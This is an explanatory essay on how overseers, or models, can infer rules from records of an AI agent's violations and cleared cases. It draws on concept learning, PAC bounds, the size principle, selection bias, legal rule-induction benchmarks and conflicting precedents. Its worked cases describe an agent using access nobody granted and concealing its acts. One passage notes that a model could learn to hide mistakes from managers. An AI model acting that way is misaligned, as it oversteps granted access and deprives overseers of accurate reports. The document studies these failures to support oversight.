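*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of a machine-learning textbook, describes Find-S, a simple program that learns a rule from examples. It considers only conjunctions, which are rules whose conditions must all hold. When the examples are violations, its first rule forbids only acts with exactly the same facts as the first violation. It then drops every condition that a later violation fails to meet.

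Case A gives a rule with six conditions, one for each factor. Case B meets only two of them: the agent used access nobody had given it (v1), and the act did not prevent a worse harm (n2 is absent). The program would therefore forbid unauthorised access unless it prevents a worse harm.

This rule is too broad, because it forbids what the agent did in Case C, a cleared case. Every other conjunction that covers both A and B drops at least one of the two remaining conditions, so it is broader still and also forbids the conduct in C. Therefore, no conjunction fits all three cases. Find-S would not detect the problem even with Case C in the record, because it ignores cleared cases. Ignoring them is safe only if the true rule is a conjunction and the record has no mistakes.

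The rule may also be too narrow. It makes an exception for preventing a worse harm only because neither violation happened to involve n2. The overseers never considered whether preventing a worse harm is an excuse, yet the rule would clear the agent in Situation F.

### How cleared cases mark the boundary

Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, proposed keeping every rule that fits the record, a set called the version space, instead of choosing one. A program can store just the narrowest and broadest of these rules and treat everything in between as still possible. A violation can widen the narrowest rules, and a cleared case can tighten the broadest.

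Four conjunctions fit Cases A and B. They respectively forbid every act, all unauthorised access, every act that fails to prevent a worse harm, and unauthorised access that fails to prevent a worse harm. No violation can contradict the rule that forbids every act. Case C eliminates all four rules, which leaves the version space empty. According to *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, an empty version space means that the record contains a mistake or that the true rule can't be written in the chosen form. The overseers may have been wrong to clear the agent in C, or they may need rules that contain the word "or".

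Suppose they allow any rule under which extra incriminating factors never help the agent and extra exculpating factors never hurt it. The narrowest such rule that fits Cases A, B and C forbids 7 of the 64 combinations of factors, and the broadest forbids 60. The result model leaves open the 53 combinations that the broadest rule forbids and the narrowest allows. Without Case C, the broadest rule would forbid all 64.

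The overseers may want a single rule that people can read. The simplest option is to keep v1 and add one condition with two alternatives, such as "v1 and either v2 or v3". Four rules of this form give the right result in all three cases. The table shows the result each rule gives for two other acts, Situation E and one in which the affected person agreed but the agent did not undo what it had done.

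| Rule | Situation E {v1, n3} | {v1, n1} |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid v1 if the agent concealed the act or an outsider lost something | allowed | allowed |
| Forbid v1 unless the agent fully undid the act and did not conceal it | allowed | forbidden |
| Forbid v1 unless the affected person agreed and no outsider lost anything | forbidden | allowed |
| Forbid v1 unless the affected person agreed and the agent fully undid the act | forbidden | forbidden |

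Case C leaves this much choice because it differs from each violation in two ways. Unlike A, it has the affected person's agreement and no concealment, and unlike B, it has the repair and no loss to an outsider. A cleared case that differed from a violation in only one factor would show that this factor mattered.

The textbook chapter recommends asking next about a case that half the remaining rules prohibit and half allow. Situation E and {v1, n1} are both such cases, so rulings on those two acts would identify one of the four rules. Under the reason model, the reasons recorded in Cases A and C already settle both acts, which leaves only the rule about agreement and outsiders' losses.

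### What violations alone can teach

E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit* contains the best-known negative result about learning from positive examples. Gold imagined a learner that sees one example after another, guesses the rule each time, and succeeds if it eventually settles on the right one. The learner can succeed with very broad families of languages if the examples include labelled non-members as well as members, but from members alone it can't learn even the family of regular languages, which are among the simplest that computer scientists study.

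Suppose a prohibition could be either a general ban on infinitely many acts or a ban on any finite list of those acts. If the learner adopts the general ban after seeing some violations, it will be wrong whenever the true rule bans only the acts seen so far, and no later violation will correct it. If it never adopts the general ban, it will never learn that rule when it is the true one.

Johnson (2004) notes that people disagree about what Gold's theorem shows, mostly when discussing how children learn language. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the overseers' 64 combinations, because a learner could memorise each forbidden combination as it came up. But the learner might not have the full list until an agent had committed every kind of forbidden act.

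In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) set a weaker requirement: the learner only has to find, with high probability, a rule that is nearly right on the mix of cases it will meet. He proved that some kinds of rule can be learned from positive examples alone under this requirement. One kind is a list of conditions, each offering a limited number of alternatives, and all four rules in the table have this form.

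His procedure starts with every possible condition up to the chosen length and deletes each one that some violation fails to meet. The resulting rule never forbids an act that the true rule allows, so it can only err by being too narrow, and its mistakes become rarer as violations accumulate. Kanade illustrates this in *Computational Learning Theory* with bananas that must meet hidden limits on length and curvature. A learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the approved bananas. The rectangle always fits inside the true limits, so the learner may reject a good banana but never accepts a bad one.

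Given only violations A and B, and conditions with up to two alternatives, the procedure is so cautious that it forbids only exact repeats of A and B. It correctly allows the act in Case C, which it has not seen, but it also allows Situation D, in which the agent did everything it did in A and also cost an outsider money. If the overseers tell the program which side each factor favours, it forbids the same seven combinations as the result model, including D.

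Valiant also describes a method for a learner that can ask questions. The learner takes a known violation, removes one fact at a time, and asks whether the remaining facts would still guarantee a violation. The answers could come from an expert or a database of past observations. Suppose the overseers believe that the affected person's agreement excuses unauthorised access if no outsider loses anything. Their answers would reduce Case A to unauthorised access without agreement, and Case B to unauthorised access that causes an outsider a loss. At most twelve questions would recover the whole rule, provided that the overseers answered them consistently. People may be less careful about invented acts than about real ones, so some questions would be worth asking twice.

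### How many cases are enough

A learner that sees both violations and cleared cases can use a general bound, proved in *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Let |H| be the number of rules under consideration, ε the acceptable error rate and δ the acceptable chance of failure. A rule that fits every one of m labelled cases has an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

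m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time has a chance below 1 − ε of getting a random case right, so its chance of getting m random cases right is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that at least one such rule among the |H| candidates gets all m cases right is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

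For each factor, a conjunction can require it to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so n factors allow 3ⁿ conjunctions, not counting the rule that forbids nothing. With CATO's 26 factors, 5% error and 95% confidence, the bound is 20 × (26 ln 3 + ln 20), or 632 cases. CATO's builders analysed 148. If a conjunction fit all 148, the same formula would guarantee only that its error rate was probably below about 21%.

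The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The cases on file and the cases to come are independent draws from the same population.
- The labels are right.
- Some rule of the chosen kind fits every case. The overseers' three cases already rule out conjunctions, so they would need a richer kind of rule and a larger record.

The table applies the formula to other kinds of rule, again with 26 factors, 5% error and 95% confidence.

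| Kind of rule | Labelled cases |
|---|---|
| Conjunction, with the side each factor favours known | 421 |
| Conjunction | 632 |
| Up to two alternatives per condition, sides known | about 4,900 |
| Up to two alternatives per condition | about 18,800 |
| Any rule at all | about 930 million |

The last figure is nearly 14 times the number of possible combinations. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and a learner may need far fewer cases in practice. But the comparison shows why it matters to decide in advance what kind of rule to look for. If the list of factors already states which side each one favours, the learner needs much less evidence.

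Choosing good concepts helps even more. Valiant suggested that a teacher may have to break a complicated concept into simpler ones and name them. The overseers could define "valid consent" as the affected person's agreement to an act that harms no outsider. The rule "forbid unauthorised access without valid consent" is then a conjunction again, and with this 27th factor the bound is 654 cases instead of 18,800. This reduction is real only if the overseers have chosen the right concept.

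### The size principle

When several rules fit the same violations, a learner can still compare how well each rule explains them. In *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) made the size principle part of a theory of how people generalise. The principle favours the narrowest rule that fits, because if a rule forbids many kinds of act, it would be a coincidence for every recorded violation to fall within a small part of that range.

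Suppose each violation is equally likely to be any of the combinations the true rule forbids. A rule that forbids s combinations gives any particular series of n violations it covers a probability of (1/s)ⁿ. "Forbid v1" covers 32 of the 64 combinations, and "forbid v1 together with v2 or v3" covers 24. If the two rules seemed equally likely beforehand, Cases A and B favour the narrower one by (32/24)², or about 1.8 to 1. Ten violations that fit both rules would favour it by about 18 to 1.

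Even ten violations are weaker evidence than Case C, which eliminates "forbid v1" entirely. The size principle also can't choose among the four rules in the earlier table, because each covers 24 combinations. The odds among these rules stay even no matter how many violations the overseers collect that fit all four.

Assuming equal starting odds can also lead to absurd results. A rule that forbids only the exact facts of A and B covers two combinations, so the size principle favours it by 144 to 1 over a rule that covers 24. Any sensible learner therefore has to start with a strong preference for general rules. The resulting odds depend heavily on that preference, which doesn't come from the cases.

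Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, used the size principle to explain why people often judge it worse to cause a harm than to let it happen. A ban on causing an outcome is narrower than a ban on causing or allowing it. If all the violations a child hears about involve someone causing the outcome, the narrower ban is the better guess. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about this research, describes experiments in which people saw examples of someone breaking a rule by causing an outcome. The participants extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to failures to prevent the outcome. Readers of Cases A and B might similarly conclude that an agent may stand by while an intruder takes an outsider's data, although the overseers have never considered such a case.

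The size principle cannot fully explain how people infer rules. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017) reports that people inferred a rule about actions from just one violation. Under the size principle, if the wider rule covers twice as many acts, one violation favours the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. The study suggests that people have already learned from other rules that most rules forbid actions, and its three experiments indicate that violations can change what people expect of new rules. The overseers' readers will bring similar expectations to the record.

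People also follow the size principle only some of the time. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that they did so more often when told explicitly that the examples came from within the category, but not consistently even then. It is reasonable for people's use of the principle to depend partly on how the examples were chosen. If overseers review and label the agent's acts as they come, whether forbidden or not, the rule doesn't affect which acts they see. Each label is then equally probable under every rule that fits it, so the size principle gives no reason to prefer a narrower rule.

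### Selective prosecution

A record of violations is rarely a representative sample of all forbidden acts. With Case C again set aside, the overseers might regard all unauthorised access as forbidden but have time to open a file only if the agent concealed what it did or an outsider complained of a loss. Every violation on record would then involve v2 or v3.

This method of selection would produce the same record under both rules, so those files are no evidence either way. A reader who treats them as a representative sample will wrongly infer the narrower rule, and will grow more confident in it as more files are collected in the same way. Ten files will seem to favour it by 18 to 1, and twenty by more than 300 to 1.

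Even partial selection of cases removes most of the evidence for the narrower rule. Suppose all combinations of concealment and loss are equally common, and overseers are ten times as likely to open a file if the act involved either one. Ten files that all involve concealment or a loss then favour the narrower rule by only about 1.4 to 1.

Selection can also make the inferred rule too broad. If the overseers settle harmless incidents with a phone call and write up only the violations, the record will never contain a case like Case C. A reader will see agents condemned for unauthorised access and none cleared. People may also not report an agent that saved them from something worse. The lack of violations with n2 would then reflect what people choose to report, and the overseers might never have considered the excuse.

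The sample bound fails for the same reason. It measures errors on future cases that resemble the recorded ones, and Kanade warns that a rule can do badly if most of the cases it is applied to come from a region its training data missed. A rule learned from complaints might predict the outcome of the next complaint very well and still guide an agent poorly when nobody is likely to complain.

The best remedy is to review some acts at random. The overseers could draw ten incidents of unauthorised access from the agent's logs, regardless of who complained. If the four combinations of concealment and loss are equally common, a quarter of such incidents will involve neither, so the sample has a 94% chance of including at least one. The verdict on that act could show which of the two rules is right. The overseers should also record how every case reached them, because later readers can't correct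 for selection without that information.

### Learning norms by watching others

People often work out rules without a record of past violations, by watching what others do and how bystanders react. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, studied this with 200 participants in the United States. In one story, a diner leaves a tray on the table while another person watches, and in the other, someone drops crumpled paper in the street. The onlooker either objects or says nothing.

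Some participants estimated how likely the people in the stories were to want something or to act on it, with and without a norm. Tan and Ong used those answers to set up a statistical model that predicted other participants' judgments of whether a norm existed. On average, people thought a norm less likely once they saw someone break it. They thought it more likely again if an onlooker objected, and took the onlooker's silence as evidence against it.

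The model in which norms affect both desires and actions matched people's average judgments closely, with a correlation of about 0.94 across the two stories. But for the tray story, a desire-only version did equally well. The littering story is clearer evidence for the full model, which had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.77 for the desire-only version. Many participants were also sure that the norm existed before they saw anyone act, so the study is weaker evidence of how people learn a rule that is new to them.

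The participants had evidence that a file of violations leaves out. They knew the onlooker had seen the act, so the onlooker's silence weakly suggested that the act was allowed. When an agent's overseers say nothing, they may not have noticed the act. Their silence would be informative only if they recorded which acts they looked at and let pass.

A program can also learn from compliance. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, point out that a method based on violations has few examples to learn from where most agents obey the rules. Their program observes an agent, infers its goal, and generates other plans that would have achieved it. If some of those plans pass through a state that agents always avoid, that state may be forbidden. For example, if travellers from Aberdeen to Paris never change planes in London although they could, there may be a rule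 against it.

The basic method assumes that nobody breaks the rules, so a single traveller who goes through London removes London from the list of possible prohibitions. An extension allows for violations. The method also assumes that the observer knows the ordinary costs and benefits of each plan, since travellers might avoid London only because it is expensive.

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, showed that such inferences can be much too broad. In their simulation, agents gather apples near a river that gradually becomes polluted and must be cleaned. A learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps, updated its belief in each of 68 possible norms, and adopted any norm once it was at least 95% confident in it. Nobody punished violations, so the learner could infer norms only from the agents'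 behaviour.

The number of norms in force ranged from one to five. By the end, the learner had adopted an average of 57% of the real norms when there was one and 82% or 83% when there were more. But only 6% to 32% of the norms it adopted were real. These averages imply that it adopted roughly nine to twelve extra norms each time. Watching for longer helped it find the real norms but also led it to adopt more that weren't in force. With five norms in force, the share of adopted norms that were real fell from 47% a quarter of the way through to 32% at the end.

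One of the extra norms was a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty, though no such ban existed. The experienced agents kept the river cleaner than that, so the learner never saw anyone move in those conditions. Oldenburg and Tan call this an accidentally fulfilled prohibition. The learner mistook a situation that never arose for one the agents were avoiding, much as Find-S turned the absence of n2 from two cases into an exception.

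Some of the extra norms were less serious mistakes because they followed logically from real ones. For example, a rule that applies when the river is more than 30% dirty also applies when it is more than 40% dirty. The learner updated its belief in each norm separately, so adopting one rule did not make it less likely to adopt another that explained the same behaviour. It also missed some real norms that were hard to obey. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay for the work, and after 300 steps the learner's confidence that this duty existed averaged only 40%.

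Better evidence would help with all these problems, and so would better initial estimates of which norms are plausible. Oldenburg and Tan suggested that language models could supply these estimates. A ban on moving beside a dirty river would then start with a very low probability, as long as the model's estimates matched people's sense of which rules a community would bother to have.

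## How well language models state the rule behind a set of judgments

A language model could also read the past cases and write down the rule itself. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Rule Induction*, published the first benchmark, or standard test, for this task. They gave models small groups of Chinese court judgments and asked for the rules the judgments in each group had in common.

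### The Legal Rule Induction benchmark

Chinese judgments cite the statutory articles they apply. Fan and colleagues collected more than 9 million civil and criminal judgments and grouped those that cited the same articles. They used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to divide each judgment into the facts, the procedure, the court's analysis and the result, and to remove the article numbers and the names of offences. For example, "theft" became "caused property loss to others". Each test gives a model 5 to 10 of these edited judgments.

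The model must then write a list of rules. Each rule needs a condition, an act that it permits, requires or forbids, and a legal consequence. It must also apply to more than half of the judgments in the group.

Three law students independently wrote the reference answers for 216 groups containing 1,620 judgments in total. The answers include 1,132 rules, of which 711 restate the statutes that the courts cited and 421 are unstated rules that the students inferred from what the courts did.

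One sample set of answers concerns people who endangered the public by arson or similar means. The main statutory rule forbids such acts and sets a sentence of 3 to 10 years. One unstated rule reduces the sentence by 20–40% for offenders who surrender and confess, and another reduces it by 10–30% for those who compensate the victims and obtain their forgiveness. A third increases the sentence if the act took place somewhere flammable.

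These rules are unstated only in that the cited statutes do not contain them in that form. Courts often state them in the judgments. In an arson case that Fan and colleagues reproduce, the court explains that surrender and a truthful confession are grounds for leniency. The test is therefore easier than inferring a rule from facts and outcomes alone, and closer to reading a file in which the overseers have recorded their reasons.

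### The gap between statutory and unstated rules

The table shows what share of the reference rules some of the models found, and what share of the rules they proposed were correct.

| Model and method | Statutory rules found | Unstated rules found | Proposed rules that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct answer | 75% | 43% | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, step by step | 71% | 38% | 76% |
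| GPT-4o, direct answer | 56% | 28% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 42% | 14% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answer | 66% | 48% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 62% | 32% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3, propose and check | 85% | 65% | 57% |
| Ministral-8B, before training | 49% | 21% | 45% |
| Ministral-8B, after training | 83% | 58% | 72% |

With every method, every model found a smaller share of the unstated rules than of the statutory ones. Fan and colleagues offer two explanations. A statutory rule had to apply to every judgment in its group, which makes it easier to spot than an unstated rule that applies to only six out of ten judgments. The models had also learned some Chinese law in training, so they could recognise a familiar statute even without the name of the offence.

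The second explanation matters more for the agent's overseers, because no model will have learned their rules in training. Research on grammar gives similar evidence. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could work out a language's features from sample text. When the models could not recognise the language, they fell back on the pattern most common among the world's languages. A model reading the overseers' files might likewise report the rule that most companies have.

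The reference answers for unstated rules also depend more on the judgment of the law students who wrote them. The students could take the statutory rules from the cited articles, but they had to infer the unstated ones from the cases. Another law student might have left out some of the unstated rules that the models missed.

### Getting more rules out of a model

When Fan and colleagues asked ten models to reason step by step before answering, a larger share of each model's proposed rules were correct, but each model found fewer of the reference rules, especially the unstated ones.

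Much of this is because the models proposed fewer rules. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o proposed about 3.3 rules per group when it answered directly and about 2 when it reasoned first. The reference answers average about 5. At 2 rules per group, GPT-4o could have found at most 39% of the reference rules, even if every rule it proposed was correct. It may have noticed other patterns and left them out, so its low score doesn't show that it missed them.

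With larger groups of judgments, the models instead found more of the reference rules but also proposed more wrong ones. Fan and colleagues think that the models responded to the longer material by producing more rules that were too broad or inaccurate. The result is a little surprising, because extra evidence should help a learner reject bad rules. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which tests models on altered rules of mathematics, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 73% with 8 examples to 87% with 512. But those examples all follow the altered rules, whereas each extra judgment also brings facts unrelated to the rule.

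They also tested a method that makes a model propose rules and then check them:

1. The model proposes a list of rules.
2. It checks each rule against the judgments and keeps those that apply to more than half.
3. It looks for further rules that are not yet on the list, and checks those too.
4. It stops when no new rule passes the check or when it reaches a set number of rounds.

All five models that used this method found more of the unstated rules. DeepSeek-V3 improved the most, from 48% to 65%. Its wrong rules also increased, from about 400 to about 640 (estimated from the percentages), so many of them passed the check.

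The check is weak because it tests only whether a rule is complete and applies to most of the judgments. A prohibition that is far too broad will pass easily unless the overseers also reject any rule that condemns a cleared case. They would also have to decide whether it is worse to include a bad rule or to miss a good one. Too many rules is better than too few if a person reviews the list, because the reviewer can delete the bad ones, but a shorter, more accurate list is safer if an agent will obey it automatically.

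### What training adds

Fan and colleagues also trained four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 4,552 groups of judgments. DeepSeek-R1 had drafted the answers for these groups using the statutes. Three of the four models then beat every larger model in the study on a score that rewards finding rules and penalizes proposing wrong ones. The best, Ministral-8B, scored 73%, compared with 67% for the best larger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 63% for DeepSeek-R1 without the statutes.

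Some of this improvement came from learning what kind of answer the test required. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B responded to the cases about endangering the public with rules about careless driving, unpaid taxes and theft, all taken from the examples in its instructions. After training, it produced relevant rules about arson, guilty pleas, surrender and compensation.

Those rules probably fit many Chinese criminal cases, so a trained model could do well by proposing the usual rules without inferring much from the judgments it was given. A useful further test would include groups of judgments in which the courts departed from their usual practice, and check whether the model's proposed rules reflected the difference. Until someone runs this test, the result is weak evidence that training on court judgments would help a model interpret the overseers' files.

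### What counts as a correct rule

DeepSeek-V3, one of the models tested, also marked the answers. Fan and colleagues reviewed its verdicts on 114 rules and agreed with 97%. This suggests that its marking was generally accurate, but the sample had only three rules from each combination of model and method, too few to show whether DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own answers.

To pass, a proposed rule had to be logically equivalent to a reference rule, and it failed if it lacked one of the three parts or named an offence. A rule that left out one condition scored the same as a rule the model had made up. These mistakes are very different for the overseers, who could repair the first by adding the missing condition but might never notice the omission if nobody checked. The scores don't show how often each mistake occurred. A rule could also fail because it described a real pattern that the law students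 had not written down.

The benchmark leaves out rules with exceptions, which are the kind the overseers need. Requiring a rule to apply to only a majority of cases makes this problem worse. The simple rule "never use access that nobody has given you" would pass because it gives the right result in Cases A and B, two of the three cases, even though the overseers cleared an agent that had broken it in Case C. Counting the cases a rule fits doesn't separate cases where the rule is irrelevant from cases that contradict it. If four judgments out of ten involve no surrender, they are no evidence against a rule about surrender, but four acquittals for an act the rule forbids would be strong evidence that the rule is wrong or has an exception.

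### Regularities that are not prohibitions

Most of the sample unstated rules concern how severe a punishment should be. An arsonist who doesn't surrender gets a longer sentence than one who does, but the crime is still arson. The rule about flammable places also only increases the punishment for an act the law already forbids, although it looks more like a prohibition and the reference answer labels it as one.

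The same difference matters in the agent's record. The overseers might suspend an agent for two weeks when they find a violation, but for only one week if the agent undid the act. A model might then conclude that undoing an act makes it acceptable. Case A shows that this is wrong, since a factor can reduce the penalty without excusing the act.

A harder problem is that courts may have habits nobody would defend. Fan and colleagues accept a pattern as an unstated rule if it reflects judicial practice and applies to more than half of the judgments in a group. If courts tended to sentence men more harshly, that tendency could qualify. It would describe what courts do and help predict future sentences. But it wouldn't be a prohibition, because it wouldn't identify any act that a man should avoid, and a court that noticed the tendency ought to correct it.

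A norm differs from a regularity in how people treat departures from it. Other judges and lawyers have grounds to criticise a decision that ignores a norm, but nobody has a good reason to complain if a judge breaks a habit of sentencing men more harshly. Norms and biases can produce the same past outcomes, so a model cannot tell them apart by predictive accuracy.

An AI system that mistakes a pattern in past judgments for a rule could learn something harmful. For example, overseers might unintentionally impose longer suspensions when a senior manager has complained. A model that treated this pattern as a rule might generate advice to avoid upsetting senior managers, which an agent could follow by hiding its mistakes from them.

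Recorded reasons help to prevent this. If a feature of the cases predicts the outcome but never appears among the overseers' reasons, someone should ask them whether they would defend relying on it. The feature may be missing because it reflects a bias, which people rarely write down, or because it reflects a norm that seemed too obvious to mention. The overseers' answer is better evidence than either the feature's correlation with the outcome or its absence from the reasons.

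### Newer models and rules outside law

Nobody appears to have published results on the benchmark for models released after early 2025. More recent legal tests don't measure whether a model can state the rule behind a set of cases. *JusticeAxis* (2026) examines how models such as Claude Sonnet 5 decide cases, and *Magis-Bench* (2026) uses questions from Brazilian examinations for future judges. The best evidence about newer models therefore comes from outside law.

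The most encouraging result is from *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), which studies how to learn one party's private exceptions to a rule that several parties share. A frontier model received the public rule and 30 records of past decisions, and the rules it stated gave the right answer for 96.9% of all valid inputs. This was a pilot with only a few runs on an artificial problem, but the task resembles the overseers' task and includes the exceptions that the legal benchmark leaves out.

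The same pilot shows why a stated rule needs more checking than a verdict. When the model received identical input twice, it gave the same answers to the test questions both times, but the two rules it stated disagreed on 450 other inputs. Two smaller models that wrote their own changes to the rule both left out the same term. Their versions fitted every record but caused 1,575 errors elsewhere. The overseers could ask a model for the rule several times and look for acts on which the stated rules disagree, since those are the acts they most need to discuss.

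A model can also act correctly without being able to state the rule. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a text game in which a player has to choose the right weapon to defeat a guardian. In one version, the guardian's class determines the weapon, unless the guardian has a particular role that overrides it. The examples always contain enough information to work out the rule. Seven human participants beat the strongest model by 13% at acting efficiently and by 30% at stating the rule. Some models played fairly well but almost always stated the rule incorrectly, and in at least one task they seem to have copied weapons from the examples. The models tested included GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash. The best models of 2026 are larger, so the gap may be narrower for them.

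The harm from step-by-step reasoning may also be limited mainly to older models. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave models example moves from games with hidden rules, such as a chess piece that slides in a straight line and then shifts diagonally by one square. On one unusual chess rule, models that answered directly, such as GPT-4o, were right 55–65% of the time, while models that reasoned first were right less than 25% of the time. But Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, found that reasoning generally helped. The best reasoning model they tested, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the hidden rule in 75% of games, compared with 41% for the best model that did not reason first.

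In these games, a model sees three examples and has to discover the category they come from. It can propose further examples and learn whether they fit. The first examples come from a small part of the category, so models usually start with a guess that is too narrow. For instance, the category might be all animals and the examples a bat and two other vertebrates. A model that guesses "vertebrates" and then asks only about other vertebrates will always be told yes, and won't find out that the category is broader unless it asks about something like an insect. Models that mostly tested examples they expected to fit succeeded much less often. GPT-5.2-Chat expected the example to fit in only 27% of its tests, compared with 66–82% for the models that did not reason first.

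The same applies to a model that can ask the overseers questions. To test whether they forbid unauthorised access only when the agent conceals it, the model should ask about Situation E, not about another concealed act.

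## Conflicting precedents, ties and cases nobody has decided

Situation F is open because no past case involved an act that prevented a worse harm (n2). A case can also be open because past decisions disagree. Suppose an agent used access nobody had given it (v1) and then fully undid the act (n3). A second panel of overseers, equal in rank to the panel that decided Case A, clears the agent because it undid the act. This is Case G, {v1, n3}, and its recorded reason is {n3}.

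Situation E has the same facts. Until now, Case A required the overseers to find a violation in E, because they had ranked unauthorised access (v1) above a complete repair (n3). The panel in Case G ranked them the other way round. If A and G have equal standing, Situation E is now a tie. If a more senior body had decided one of them, the overseers would have to follow that decision.

Under the result model, the two cases are consistent, because only the agent in Case A concealed the act. They conflict only because the overseers wrote in Case A that the access alone was enough.

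In E, the overseers have to decide which of two panels was right, while in F they have to think about an excuse that nobody has considered.

### Reasoning from an inconsistent case base

The basic reason model permits a decision only if all the resulting rankings are consistent. With Case G in the case base, the rankings are inconsistent whatever the overseers decide next, so the model would permit no decision, even about an act that has nothing to do with access or repairs. Canavotto studies a more permissive rule, suggested by Horty, that permits a decision if it adds no new inconsistency to the case base.

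In symbols, let Γ be the case base, and let inc(Γ) be the set of pairs of opposing reasons that past cases have ranked both ways. The overseers may add a decision c if

inc(Γ ∪ {c}) ⊆ inc(Γ).

Cases A, B, C and G contain one inconsistency, between {v1} and {n3}. In Situation E, the overseers may either repeat the ranking from A and find a violation because of v1, or repeat the ranking from G and clear the agent because of n3. Both decisions are allowed because neither adds an inconsistency.

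Situation D, {v1, v2, v3, n3}, must still be a violation, because clearing the agent there would add a new inconsistency. The only reason to clear the agent would be n3, and that would rank {n3} above {v1, v2}. In Case A the overseers ranked {v1, v2} above {n3}. The panel in Case G did not dispute that ranking, because the agent in G concealed nothing.

| Facts | Before Case G | After Case G |
|---|---|---|
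| D: v1, v2, v3, n3 | violation | violation |
| E: v1, n3 | violation | open |
| F: v1, v2, n2 | open | open |
| v1, n2, n3 | open | cleared |

The last row shows that Case G affects more than Situation E. If a repair outweighs unauthorised access, then a repair together with the prevention of a worse harm must outweigh it too. Adding G settles three more of the 64 combinations and reopens one, which raises the number settled from 18 to 20. Two of the three newly settled combinations contain no incriminating factor. If the panel made a mistake in Case G, the mistake now also binds later overseers in cases that A had left open.

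Canavotto gives a quick test for applying the rule. A past case defeats a proposed decision if it had the opposite outcome, its reason is present in the new case, and the proposed reason was present in the past case. A past case supports a proposed decision if it had the same outcome, its reason is part of the proposed reason, and it contained every opposing factor in the new case. A decision is impermissible when at least one past case defeats it and none supports it.

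Case A defeats the proposal to clear the agent in D. Case G doesn't support it, because the agent in G concealed nothing and caused no outsider a loss. In E, each outcome has one case that defeats it and one that supports it. The test needs at most two comparisons per past case, so CATO's 148 cases would need fewer than 300. Adding factors to the list doesn't increase the number of comparisons.

The test also explains why conflicting precedents never impose contradictory duties, since it always permits at least one decision. Suppose the overseers may not find a violation even if they rely on every incriminating factor present. Then some past case defeats that decision. In that case, the old agent was cleared for a reason that is also present now, although all of today's incriminating factors were present then. The case therefore supports clearing the new agent on the basis of every exculpating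 factor present, so the overseers may clear it.

The result model has no such safeguard when precedents conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example from trade secret law. In two cases, the plaintiff had taken security measures, but the product could be reverse engineered. The first plaintiff won despite having disclosed the secret to outsiders. The second lost because the product could be reverse engineered, even though the defendant had deceived them. If a new case has all four facts, the result model requires the plaintiff to win under the first precedent and lose under the second. Under Canavotto's rule, the court could decide the case either way.

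### Ranking the precedents

Courts have several ways to rank conflicting decisions before they treat a case as a tie. The English Court of Appeal set out its rules in *Young v Bristol Aeroplane* (1944). It normally follows its past decisions, but if two of them conflict, it must choose between them. It must not follow a past decision that conflicts with a decision of the country's highest court. It need not follow a decision made *per incuriam*, meaning that the judges overlooked a statute or binding precedent that would have affected the result.

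Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, turn devices like these into a procedure:

1. Collect the earlier relevant decisions by courts whose decisions bind the present court.
2. Remove any decision that a court with the power to do so has overruled.
3. Remove any decision that the present court itself made *per incuriam*. A lower court must still follow a higher court's decision, even if the higher court overlooked something.
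4. Keep only the decisions of the highest court among those that remain.
5. Follow the most recent one.

The latest decision is preferred because political, economic or social changes may have altered the court's approach. According to Di Florio and colleagues, courts in the United States use this principle. The order of the steps matters because a recent decision by a junior court doesn't displace an older one by a senior court.

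The procedure has an odd result for Cases A and G, because the outcome of Situation E depends on who reviews it. Suppose the overseers' own decisions bind them, and a precedent is relevant whenever its recorded reason applies. If the panel in Case G had no power to overrule Case A, its decision counts as *per incuriam*, so the overseers must disregard G and find a violation in Situation E. But a junior team that is bound by the overseers' decisions may not disregard G, and must clear the agent because G is the later case.

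If the panel did have the power to overrule Case A, both the overseers and the junior team would follow G. The file for Case G should therefore record whether the panel had read Case A and meant to overrule it. Otherwise, later overseers can't tell whether the panel changed the policy on purpose or overlooked Case A. The *Young* rule, which lets them choose between the two cases, may then be the most honest way to treat them.

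The procedure can still end in a tie when two decisions are effectively simultaneous. Di Florio and colleagues count decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous if neither court could have read the other's reasons. They prove that the procedure gives a single answer whenever there is at least one binding precedent and no two of the highest-ranking ones are simultaneous. A company with many panels working in parallel would often fail to meet the second condition.

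*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, published in 2025, expresses the same ideas in a formal language. In its main example, six past cases are relevant to a new one, four decided for the plaintiff and two for the defendant. Two of the six come from courts with no authority over the present court, and the Supreme Court has overruled another, which leaves three precedents for the court to weigh.

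### How often past cases conflict

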